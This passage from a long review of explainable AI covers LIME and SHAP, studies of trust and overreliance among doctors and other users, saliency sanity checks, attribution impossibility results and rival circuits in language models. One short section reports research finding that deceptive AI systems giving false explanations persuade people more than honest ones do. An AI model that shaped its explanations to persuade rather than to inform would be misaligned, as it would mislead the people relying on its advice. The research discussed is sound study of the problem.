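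Afroogh and colleagues compare this to Russell's paradox, but it involves no such contradiction. Russell's paradox concerns the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, which would contain itself if and only if it didn't. An explanation that removes a model's opacity has succeeded, even if nobody needs the explanation afterwards. A complete and faithful match to the model doesn't guarantee this success, because an exact copy of the pneumonia network would be just as hard to understand as the original.

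The bigger mistake is the step from M₂ to M₃. Someone with an incomplete explanation needs to know how wrong it is and for which cases, which doesn't necessarily require another explanation. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the London Tube map, which draws winding tunnels as neat lines. A passenger doesn't need a second map to explain the first if she knows that it is reliable about which stations are connected and unreliable about the shape of the route.

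For M₂, the equivalent is a measured error on a stated range of cases. If each case x has a weight π(x), one measure is

error = √( Σ π(x) [M₁(x) − M₂(x)]² / Σ π(x) ).

Anyone who can run both models can calculate this without an M₃. In the earlier LIME example with the metal token and the cloudy area, the simple model's scores differed from the network's by 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08. With LIME's weights, the error is 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The range is only four versions of one X-ray, so this figure doesn't measure the error for other patients, but within that range there is no regress.

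This measures only whether the outputs agree, and the second model of COMPAS showed that agreement isn't enough. To check whether an explanation names the right features, researchers have to change the features and see what the opaque model does. Under a test Sullivan proposes, the model's decision should stay the same when we remove everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. Measuring this doesn't require a third model either, so the regress argument fails. But if nobody has measured an explanation's errors, any part of it might be wrong.

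### Useful falsehoods in science

Oh compared post-hoc explanations to physicists' frictionless models. A more detailed version of this defence uses the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature by assuming that its molecules never interact. Real molecules interact, but the law still helps people understand why a balloon expands when it warms.

Fleisher uses this example to answer critics such as Rudin. They argue that an explanation model calculates differently from the original and matches it imperfectly, and that such a model probably can't provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, because the gas law has both faults and still provides understanding. LIME's falsehoods can help in similar ways. They simplify the explanation, show which features hardly matter by setting their influence to zero, and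 direct attention to small changes that a person might be able to make, such as a loan applicant earning slightly more. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, draws on the same idea, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin called "felicitous falsehoods".

The gas law shows that a false model can be a good explanation, but it doesn't show that LIME's models are good explanations. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the Dutch model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later dropped. The Dutch model distorted something that mattered to the result. Physicists can add terms to the gas law for the interactions between molecules and check that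 these make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. They also know that the law fails at high pressure, and use a different equation there.

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP often fail this standard. In one comparison she cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the opaque model, and LIME often did worse. Fleisher concedes that different methods often give different answers about which features mattered, and that many current explanations may be poorly supported. The comparison with science therefore shows that post-hoc explanations can provide understanding, but each one needs evidence to support it, as the gas law did.

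### What would replace XAI

Two of the critics' objections hold. There is little reason to use an opaque model and explain it afterwards when a readable one predicts equally well, and explaining a model does not by itself explain the world. Neither objection is a reason to stop using post-hoc methods to look for faults. Rudin herself writes that "even an explainable model" would have exposed the pneumonia network's use of portable scanners.

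Afroogh and colleagues would also keep these methods, but for developers. Their proposed programme has four parts. In "Interactive AI", experts would work with AI systems and certify their outputs, and everyone else would rely on the experts, as patients rely on pharmacists. "AI Epistemology" would set standards for when a system's outputs count as knowledge. "User-Sensible AI" would adapt systems to particular groups, such as children or hospital patients, usually with a professional acting as intermediary. "Model-Centered Interpretability" would give developers LIME, SHAP and mechanistic methods for studying and repairing models, on condition that nobody presents the results as explanations of the world.

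The programme depends on separating a pragmatic level from an epistemic one. At the pragmatic level, people need to know whether they can act on a system's outputs, and certification is supposed to establish that even if the system stays opaque. At the epistemic level, researchers try to understand how the system works and whether it produces real knowledge. This separation lets Afroogh and colleagues accept opaque systems in hospitals while supporting research into what goes on inside them.

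People who want to contest a decision don't clearly belong to either level. An applicant refused a loan has a practical reason to ask what the refusal was based on, and she couldn't learn that from a certificate showing that the system is usually right. She needs an explanation of the model that is true in her case.

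## Do explanations help people rely on AI correctly?

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not help a doctor who misreads it or never looks at it, yet many researchers assume it will help. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reviewed 172 AI papers that discussed trust and found that 108 connected it with transparency or explainability. Researchers usually assumed that explanations build trust, often without evidence.

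### Trusting, following and relying correctly

An explanation could change how much people say they trust a system, how often they follow its advice, or whether they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Only the last is correct reliance. Studies often measure one outcome and draw conclusions about another. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise research that treats programmers' acceptance of AI-written code as trust. A programmer may accept code because she is short of time, and many programmers use assistants whose accuracy they distrust.

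Suppose doctors judge whether each of 100 X-rays shows pneumonia, with advice from an AI system that is right about only 50 of them, because the researchers deliberately included many of its mistakes. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Correct advice followed, out of 50 | 35 | 40 |
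| Wrong advice followed, out of 50 | 15 | 20 |
| All advice followed, out of 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 70 |

The explanations made the doctors more trusting and more compliant, but five new mistakes cancelled out five new correct decisions.

The same change would look like a success with a more accurate system. If the advice had been right for 90 of the 100 X-rays, and the doctors had followed correct and wrong advice at the same rates as before, explanations would have raised their correct decisions from 70 to 78. But the explanations still wouldn't have helped them tell correct advice from wrong advice, and they could have made 90 correct decisions by following all the advice.

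Judging reliance one case at a time also makes little sense. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of an answer, she should follow the system, even though it will occasionally be wrong.

### Stated trust and empty explanations

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular kind of system well.

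Explanations may not cause even this weak link, since people who already trust a system may be more willing to call it understandable. It is also unclear how Atf and Lewis selected studies, because they say they excluded qualitative studies but count 30 of the 90 as measuring trust through interviews and observation. The correlation also can't show whether the systems deserved the trust people placed in them. Baltes and colleagues note that explanations often reduce trust, which is the right result when an explanation reveals a fault.

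People can also respond to an explanation that contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people waiting at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a photocopier. When the person had 20 pages, this empty reason worked no better than giving none.

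In a small 2019 laboratory study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, people used an app that recommended meals. Those who received empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who received real ones. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports that people came to believe in the performance of a supposed AI system that did nothing. A high trust rating is therefore poor evidence that people learned anything from an explanation.

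### When people can see the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured what people did as well as what they said. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model's formula was a weighted sum of either two or eight features of the apartment. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the predictions. The predictions were almost always the same in every version, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

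In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. They were also slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment. The people who saw the two-feature formula didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely, although the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

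The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was much too high. Participants who saw the formula had the information needed to spot this, yet they corrected the price less than those who didn't see it.

They may have had too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the apartment's odd layout almost eliminated the difference. The participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the layout without help. Still, the finding is a problem for Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions should use readable models, because users may not find a readable model's mistakes even when they have the chance.

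### People and AI together

Studies often report that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI alone was usually more accurate than people using its advice. In one, people trying to detect fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with AI advice, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Explanations could have improved such results just by making people follow the AI's advice more often.

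Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. After screening, each version of each task had about 100 participants.

For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. When LIME also highlighted the words behind the answer, their accuracy was 88%, not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either, even when a human expert wrote them.

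For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, a difference not visible in the averages. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

LIME had earlier helped people choose the better of two newsgroup classifiers. Choosing a classifier is easier in one respect than judging a single answer, because a few strange explanations can show that a classifier relies on irrelevant features. A person who knows this may still not know whether a particular answer is wrong, because a bad classifier gets many answers right.

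### Doctors and biased advice

The most direct test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad medical model is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

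Each clinician then saw three cases with advice from a standard model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. The researchers chose at random which clinicians would also see heatmaps explaining the advice. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Advice | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

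One biased model estimated a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmaps had a good reason to ignore the model's advice, as a doctor would if a heatmap highlighted the metal token.

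The bad advice, not the heatmaps, caused the 9.1-point fall in accuracy, since accuracy fell even more without heatmaps. The heatmaps may have reduced the harm slightly, but the difference of 2.3 points (calculated before rounding) was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with heatmaps. The heatmaps are therefore very unlikely to have removed all of the harm, but they could have removed more than half of it.

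Other medical studies also find that the advice matters much more than the explanation. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses for patients on a computer. AI suggestions changed their prescriptions, but adding a list of important features had no further influence. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not predict whether the explanations had influenced them, which is another reason not to rely on such ratings.

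More favourable results are hard to interpret without knowing which advice people saw. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so an explanation that made people agree with everything would have scored perfectly.

### Explanations written by language models

A heatmap can look strange when a model is wrong, but a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

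The length of an explanation can also mislead people. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Bansal's beer review study showed that explaining a wrong answer can do harm even when nobody intends it. A system that chose its explanations to persuade could do this on purpose, and the harm may be worse. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that false explanations could persuade people more than honest ones and strengthen their belief in misinformation.

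### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld argue that explanations often fail to improve decisions because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. A quotation from a trusted biography is enough to verify an AI's answer that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. But if an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer might end by calling the film terrible.

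Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so these participants could check the suggestion by following the path.

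In the first of five studies, with 340 people, highlighted paths made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, they reduced overreliance (people accepted fewer wrong answers). Checking a highlighted path through a large maze takes much less effort than solving the maze. Later studies found that paths reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and that people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right.

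Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit. This would explain many of the earlier failures, since people have little reason to check an explanation if checking takes as long as doing the task. The conclusion also fits the photocopier experiment, in which an empty reason stopped persuading people when the request was larger.

Fok and Weld looked for the same pattern in 29 earlier comparisons. They judged that the explanations in 24 of them didn't let people verify the AI's answers, and none of the 24 showed people with explanations clearly outperforming both people alone and the AI alone. The explanations in the other five did allow verification, and people with explanations clearly outperformed both in all five. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.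 A fairer test would have people classify the explanations without seeing the results.

Even a good explanation may let people confirm an answer but not rule it out. If the path an AI suggests through a maze crosses a wall, that route fails, but the exit might still be the right one. Many important predictions can't be checked when they are made. No explanation can let a judge verify that a defendant will commit another crime, because that is still in the future and may depend on things that neither the judge nor the model has information about.

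When an AI marks a spot on a scan, the mark helps a radiologist check some findings more than others. If it marks a small fracture she overlooked, she can look again and see it. But if it marks a shadow that might be pneumonia or fluid, she knows where to look and still has to make the diagnosis.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Explanations might also work better if people had to think before agreeing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", such as making people give their own answer before they see the AI's. This reduced overreliance compared with just showing an explanation. The apartment experiments also suggest that thinking first helps. In the third, people priced every apartment before learning about the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than people who saw it in the first two experiments. But these were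 separate experiments that also differed in other ways.

Forcing people to think has drawbacks. Participants tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that asked its customers which version they preferred might choose the wrong one. Forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that it made people reject more correct advice. A hospital would have to check that doctors gained more by catching the AI's errors than they lost by ignoring its good advice.

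### Why an honest explanation can fail

Careless users or poor explanations might account for the failures in all these experiments. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that explanation can fail even when the user is careful and the explanation is good.

The model has an explainer, such as an AI system, and a listener. Both are honest and rational, want the same thing, and communicate perfectly. The explainer knows N concepts, including the one it wants to explain, and the listener already knows K of the others. To succeed, the explainer has to find one of these shared concepts and connect it to the new one. Every concept in the explainer's network connects to every other, and the listener accepts any connection, however long. The only difficulty is that neither knows which concepts they share, so the explainer has to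 try its concepts one at a time.

The average number of attempts needed is

N / (K + 1).

With 300 concepts, 10 of them shared, that is about 27 attempts. Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that they share less than they had hoped. They should stop when the expected benefit of another attempt no longer justifies the time.

Suppose they start with no idea how many concepts they share and treat every number as equally likely. They would then give the first attempt a 1 in 2 chance of success, falling to 1 in f + 2 after f failures. If success is worth ten times the effort of an attempt, they should give up after nine failures. With 10 shared concepts out of 300, they would give up about 73% of the time, even though a good explanation exists.

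If they start out confident that they share a certain number of concepts, they will search for longer, because a few failures won't change their minds. The search is harder for an explainer with more concepts if the number of shared concepts stays the same. Truong and colleagues conclude that people may always have to trust complex AI systems without explanations, and that developers should give them better reasons to do so, such as a good record in a particular field.

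The model proves that explanation can fail under these conditions, but not that it usually will. Its explainer searches almost blindly, whereas a good teacher starts from a fair idea of what her students know. A language model trained on thousands of medical textbooks could also guess which concepts a doctor is likely to know. And when the search stops, the listener could still reject the advice or ask for other evidence rather than trust it.

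### Useful explanations and true ones

In the model, the listener accepts any connection the explainer offers. Real people often do the same, so experiments on users can't show whether an explanation is true.

An explanation can be useful even if it misdescribes how an answer was found. Fok and Weld point out that people often solve a problem by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. Someone else can still use that justification to check the answer. Similarly, a highlighted path through a maze is helpful if it reaches the exit, even if the AI found the exit by a different method.

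An accurate explanation can also fail to help people. The heatmaps that pointed to patients' bones correctly suggested that the biased model was using signs of age, but clinicians who saw them did not do significantly better. They might have done just as badly if the heatmaps had wrongly pointed to the lungs. Researchers would have needed to experiment on the model instead of the clinicians to find out whether the heatmaps were accurate.

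## Can an explanation be shown to be true of the model?

A simple way to test a heatmap is to damage the model and see whether the heatmap changes. If replacing the pneumonia network's weights with random numbers left its heatmaps the same, the heatmaps could not have been showing what the network had learned.

### Heatmaps of damaged networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test on several kinds of heatmap in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights of trained image-recognition networks layer by layer, starting with the layer closest to the output. In another test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A network can memorise these labels, but it learns nothing about what makes a picture a bird, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

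The simplest heatmap shows the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and it passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative influences while computing the gradient, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird", so people judging the heatmaps by eye could easily miss the fault.

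These results depend partly on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed those tests, so a method can fail on one set of images and pass on another. Passing shows only that a heatmap depends on the model's weights, not that it describes their effect correctly.

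### A limit on feature scores

Another way to test a method is to work out mathematically what anyone could infer from its scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) does this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a "baseline" set of cases. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

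Suppose a loan applicant earns $40,000 and wants to know whether earning slightly more would help. To keep the example small, income is the only feature, and the baseline consists of two people who earn $20,000 and $80,000. Here are two made-up models:

| Income | Model A's approval score | Model B's approval score |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $35,000 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| $40,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
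| $45,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| $80,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both models average 0.40 over the baseline, so any complete method gives income a score of 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.10 in both. But a raise to $45,000 would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B, so she can't learn from the score whether the raise would help her.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any number of features. For any two ways a model might behave near a case, there are models that behave in those ways and give the feature the same score. Any test that uses only the score therefore satisfies

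specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance that it reports nothing when the behaviour is absent. Both values are for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so in the worst case the score is no better than a coin toss.

The theorem also requires that the baseline include cases outside the range the user is asking about, as it does here, and that the model come from a class flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere. Most neural networks are this flexible, but linear models are not.

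A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both tasks. On simple tabular data, the gradient and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, could do better. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, every method did about as well as guessing.

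Their remedy is to test the model directly by changing an input and running it again. The bank can rerun the model with the applicant's income set to $45,000, and researchers can paint out the metal token and see whether the score drops. Doing this for many cases takes more computation than producing a single heatmap, but it shows what people wanted to learn from the heatmap.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit on feature rankings. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a model uses two blood pressure readings taken a minute apart. One training run might make it rely more on the earlier reading and another on the later one, with equal accuracy. A ranking that is faithful to each trained model will then change from one run to the next. A ranking that stays the same must either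 be false of one of the models or leave the two readings unordered, which makes it incomplete.

### A large weight on an irrelevant input

Even a correct account of what a model computes can mislead. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss models that have to remove noise from their inputs. In the simplest version, which Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, set out, one input is the signal z plus some noise η, and the other is the noise alone:

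x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η.

The best model computes x₁ − x₂, so the inputs get equally large weights of 1 and −1. If z is 1 or −1 and the noise is 2 or −2, there are four cases:

| Answer (z) | x₁ | x₂ | Model's output (x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

x₂ alone doesn't help predict the answer, because for each answer it is 2 in one case and −2 in the other. An input that improves predictions without being predictive by itself is called a suppressor variable, as age was in the loan model. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model may use age to determine whether a patient's reading is unusual.

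Wilming and colleagues analysed a slightly more general version, in which the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical. Most of the popular methods they studied, including LIME and SHAP, gave the suppressor some importance. Deleting features to check the explanation doesn't expose the problem. If we set x₂ to zero in the table, the model's output is just x₁, which has the right sign in only two of the four cases, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. This seems to confirm that x₂ matters.

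The feature x₂ does affect the model's output, so the attribution is correct, but someone who takes x₂ to be evidence about the answer is misreading it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws a similar distinction between two versions of SHAP. One describes how a particular model behaves, the other reflects correlations in the data, and each suits a different purpose.

Haufe and colleagues are stricter, arguing that a method should give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the answer. They apply this requirement whether people use attributions to check models against expert knowledge, to make discoveries or to decide what to change in the world. The requirement is too strict if it means judging each feature separately. *cc-Shapley* (2026) includes an example of two features that are uninformative separately but informative together. Similarly,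 if a hallway light has a switch at each end, you need to know the positions of both switches to tell whether the light is on.

The "pattern" method measures how much each input varies together with the model's output. In this example it gives the suppressor no credit: in the table, x₁ gets a value of 1 and x₂ gets 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to more complex models. But someone who saw only the pattern would not learn that the model needs x₂ to work.

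A doctor might need both kinds of information. If a heatmap marks the metal token, the network could be treating the token as a sign of pneumonia, which would be a fault. It could also be using the token to correct for differences between the hospitals' scanners, which might improve its predictions. The heatmap could look the same either way, and Haufe and colleagues point out that a readable model would leave the same doubt.

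### Explanations of random networks

Methods for looking inside a network can also produce explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers demonstrated a similar problem in brain imaging by putting a dead salmon in a scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. This happened because the analysis tested many small regions without allowing for how many would seem to respond by chance.

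*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) collects similar results from AI. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find seemingly meaningful features in language models with random weights. They have also found circuits, small parts of a network that can reproduce its behaviour on a task, in random networks. The paper adds a new demonstration that ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomised version of the language model BERT. A simple classifier could still use the activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

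The paper separates four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error** is ordinary statistical noise, such as a result that changes when researchers use a different random seed. It also includes the salmon's problem of running many tests without correcting for it.
- **Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a weighted sum describes a model whose features interact strongly.
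- **Mismatch between measurement and claim** occurs when researchers measure one thing and report another. They might show that a network contains information about the hospital and claim that it uses the information.
- **Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

Larger samples and better statistics can reduce estimation error. Comparing a network with a random one can expose many mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to resolve because it can remain even with unlimited data if researchers keep asking the same questions.

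The comparison with random networks works as follows. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and record how well the explanation fits. They then do the same for B copies of the network with random weights. If k of the random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random copy matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With 100 copies, p could be as low as 1/101.

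The researchers tried this on BERT with 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies. Classifiers that used the trained network's activations detected sentiment better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't significantly beat the random copies at any layer. One likely reason is that a word such as "terrible" reveals the sentiment by itself, and enough information about the word survives random processing. Other results did pass the test. BERT's middle layers beat the random copies at identifying parts of speech, and the last layers of another language model, Pythia-160m, beat them at predicting where places are on a map.

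This test is easy to run and would be worth applying to claims about medical networks, because an untrained network might also preserve enough of an X-ray to reveal which hospital it came from. But two incompatible explanations can both fit a trained network better than they fit any random copy, so passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

### When two explanations fit equally well

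To say when the evidence singles out one explanation, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task by three choices. Researchers choose which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations to allow and how to measure error. An explanation e then has an average error of

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures the difference between the two answers. The task is identifiable if only one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore.

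A tiny network shows how this can fail. Its input is 0 or 1, equally often. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. There are four possible circuits, and to test one we switch off every unit outside it. We can also ask what happens when someone forces a unit to be 1. The table gives the share of cases in which each circuit would predict the wrong output:

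| Circuit | Normal operation | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits, "A only", "B only" and "both A and B", match the network perfectly in normal operation. Choosing the smallest doesn't identify the right one, because "A only" and "B only" are the same size and the network treats A and B identically. Forcing a unit to a fixed value does distinguish them. When B is forced to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the "A only" circuit ignores B and is wrong whenever the input is 0. The "B only" circuit fails in the same way when A is forced to 1, so only the circuit with both units matches the network in all these tests.

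### Counting the rivals

Real networks have far more than two units, and the number of rival explanations can be very large. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, which assign every neuron a simple logical operation such as "and" or "or", for a total of 45,543 explanations of one very small network. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might be carrying them out. Interchange interventions gave a perfect score to 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

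The problem grew with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but adding tasks beyond four made little further difference. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

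These totals may overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. An engineer repairing the network would care about both differences, but a doctor who wants to know whether it relies on lungs or tokens wouldn't care which neurons are involved.

### Many circuits in language models

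Language models are much too large to search completely, but researchers have also found rival circuits in them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for using the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both always preferred the right name.

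Chen and colleagues found 20 such circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. One circuit had only three connections. When they banned any one of the three, they could still find another good circuit. They conclude that the model has many distinct mechanisms for the task, and that nobody should describe a circuit as *the* mechanism.

Another result from the same study makes this conclusion less certain. Removing either of the first two circuits from the full model reduced its accuracy to about 46%, although nearly all of the other circuit remained. If both circuits were complete mechanisms working side by side, we might expect the remaining one to keep the model working. The few connections they share may have been essential, or the search may have assembled circuits that work in isolation but not within the rest of the model.

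Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, the largest with 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D A B C" the model should produce "D". They varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, as if the model used a different method for each.

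But connections from the circuit for one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap activations between rare and common words without disturbing the copying. To check that their tests could detect a difference, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished them. The tests could still have missed very small differences, or differences between features within one part of the model.

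Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a mechanism. Chen and colleagues distinguish circuits mainly by their connections, while Makou and colleagues ask whether the circuits do the same thing. Two circuits could share few connections and still compute the same steps. Makou and colleagues also didn't design their search to favor circuits with little overlap, so they were less likely to find them. A core that is enough for the task might not be necessary for it. Both results could therefore be right, but Makou and colleagues have better evidence about what their circuits compute, because they tested the circuits on each other's inputs.

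Their work also shows that a circuit's measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers score it. Many studies select certain connections but leave in every other connection that starts from the same parts of the model. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a problem that neither conclusion resolves. They compared circuits for six tasks in five models with up to four billion weights. Circuits built from large components were mostly the same for every example of a task, but removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits built from individual neurons were specific to their tasks but changed from example to example. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit appeared in the circuits for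 at least half of the examples.

The circuit found also depended heavily on the search method. Two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical. One of those methods produced circuits for *different* tasks that overlapped by 0.56. A circuit could therefore reflect the method that found it more than the task.

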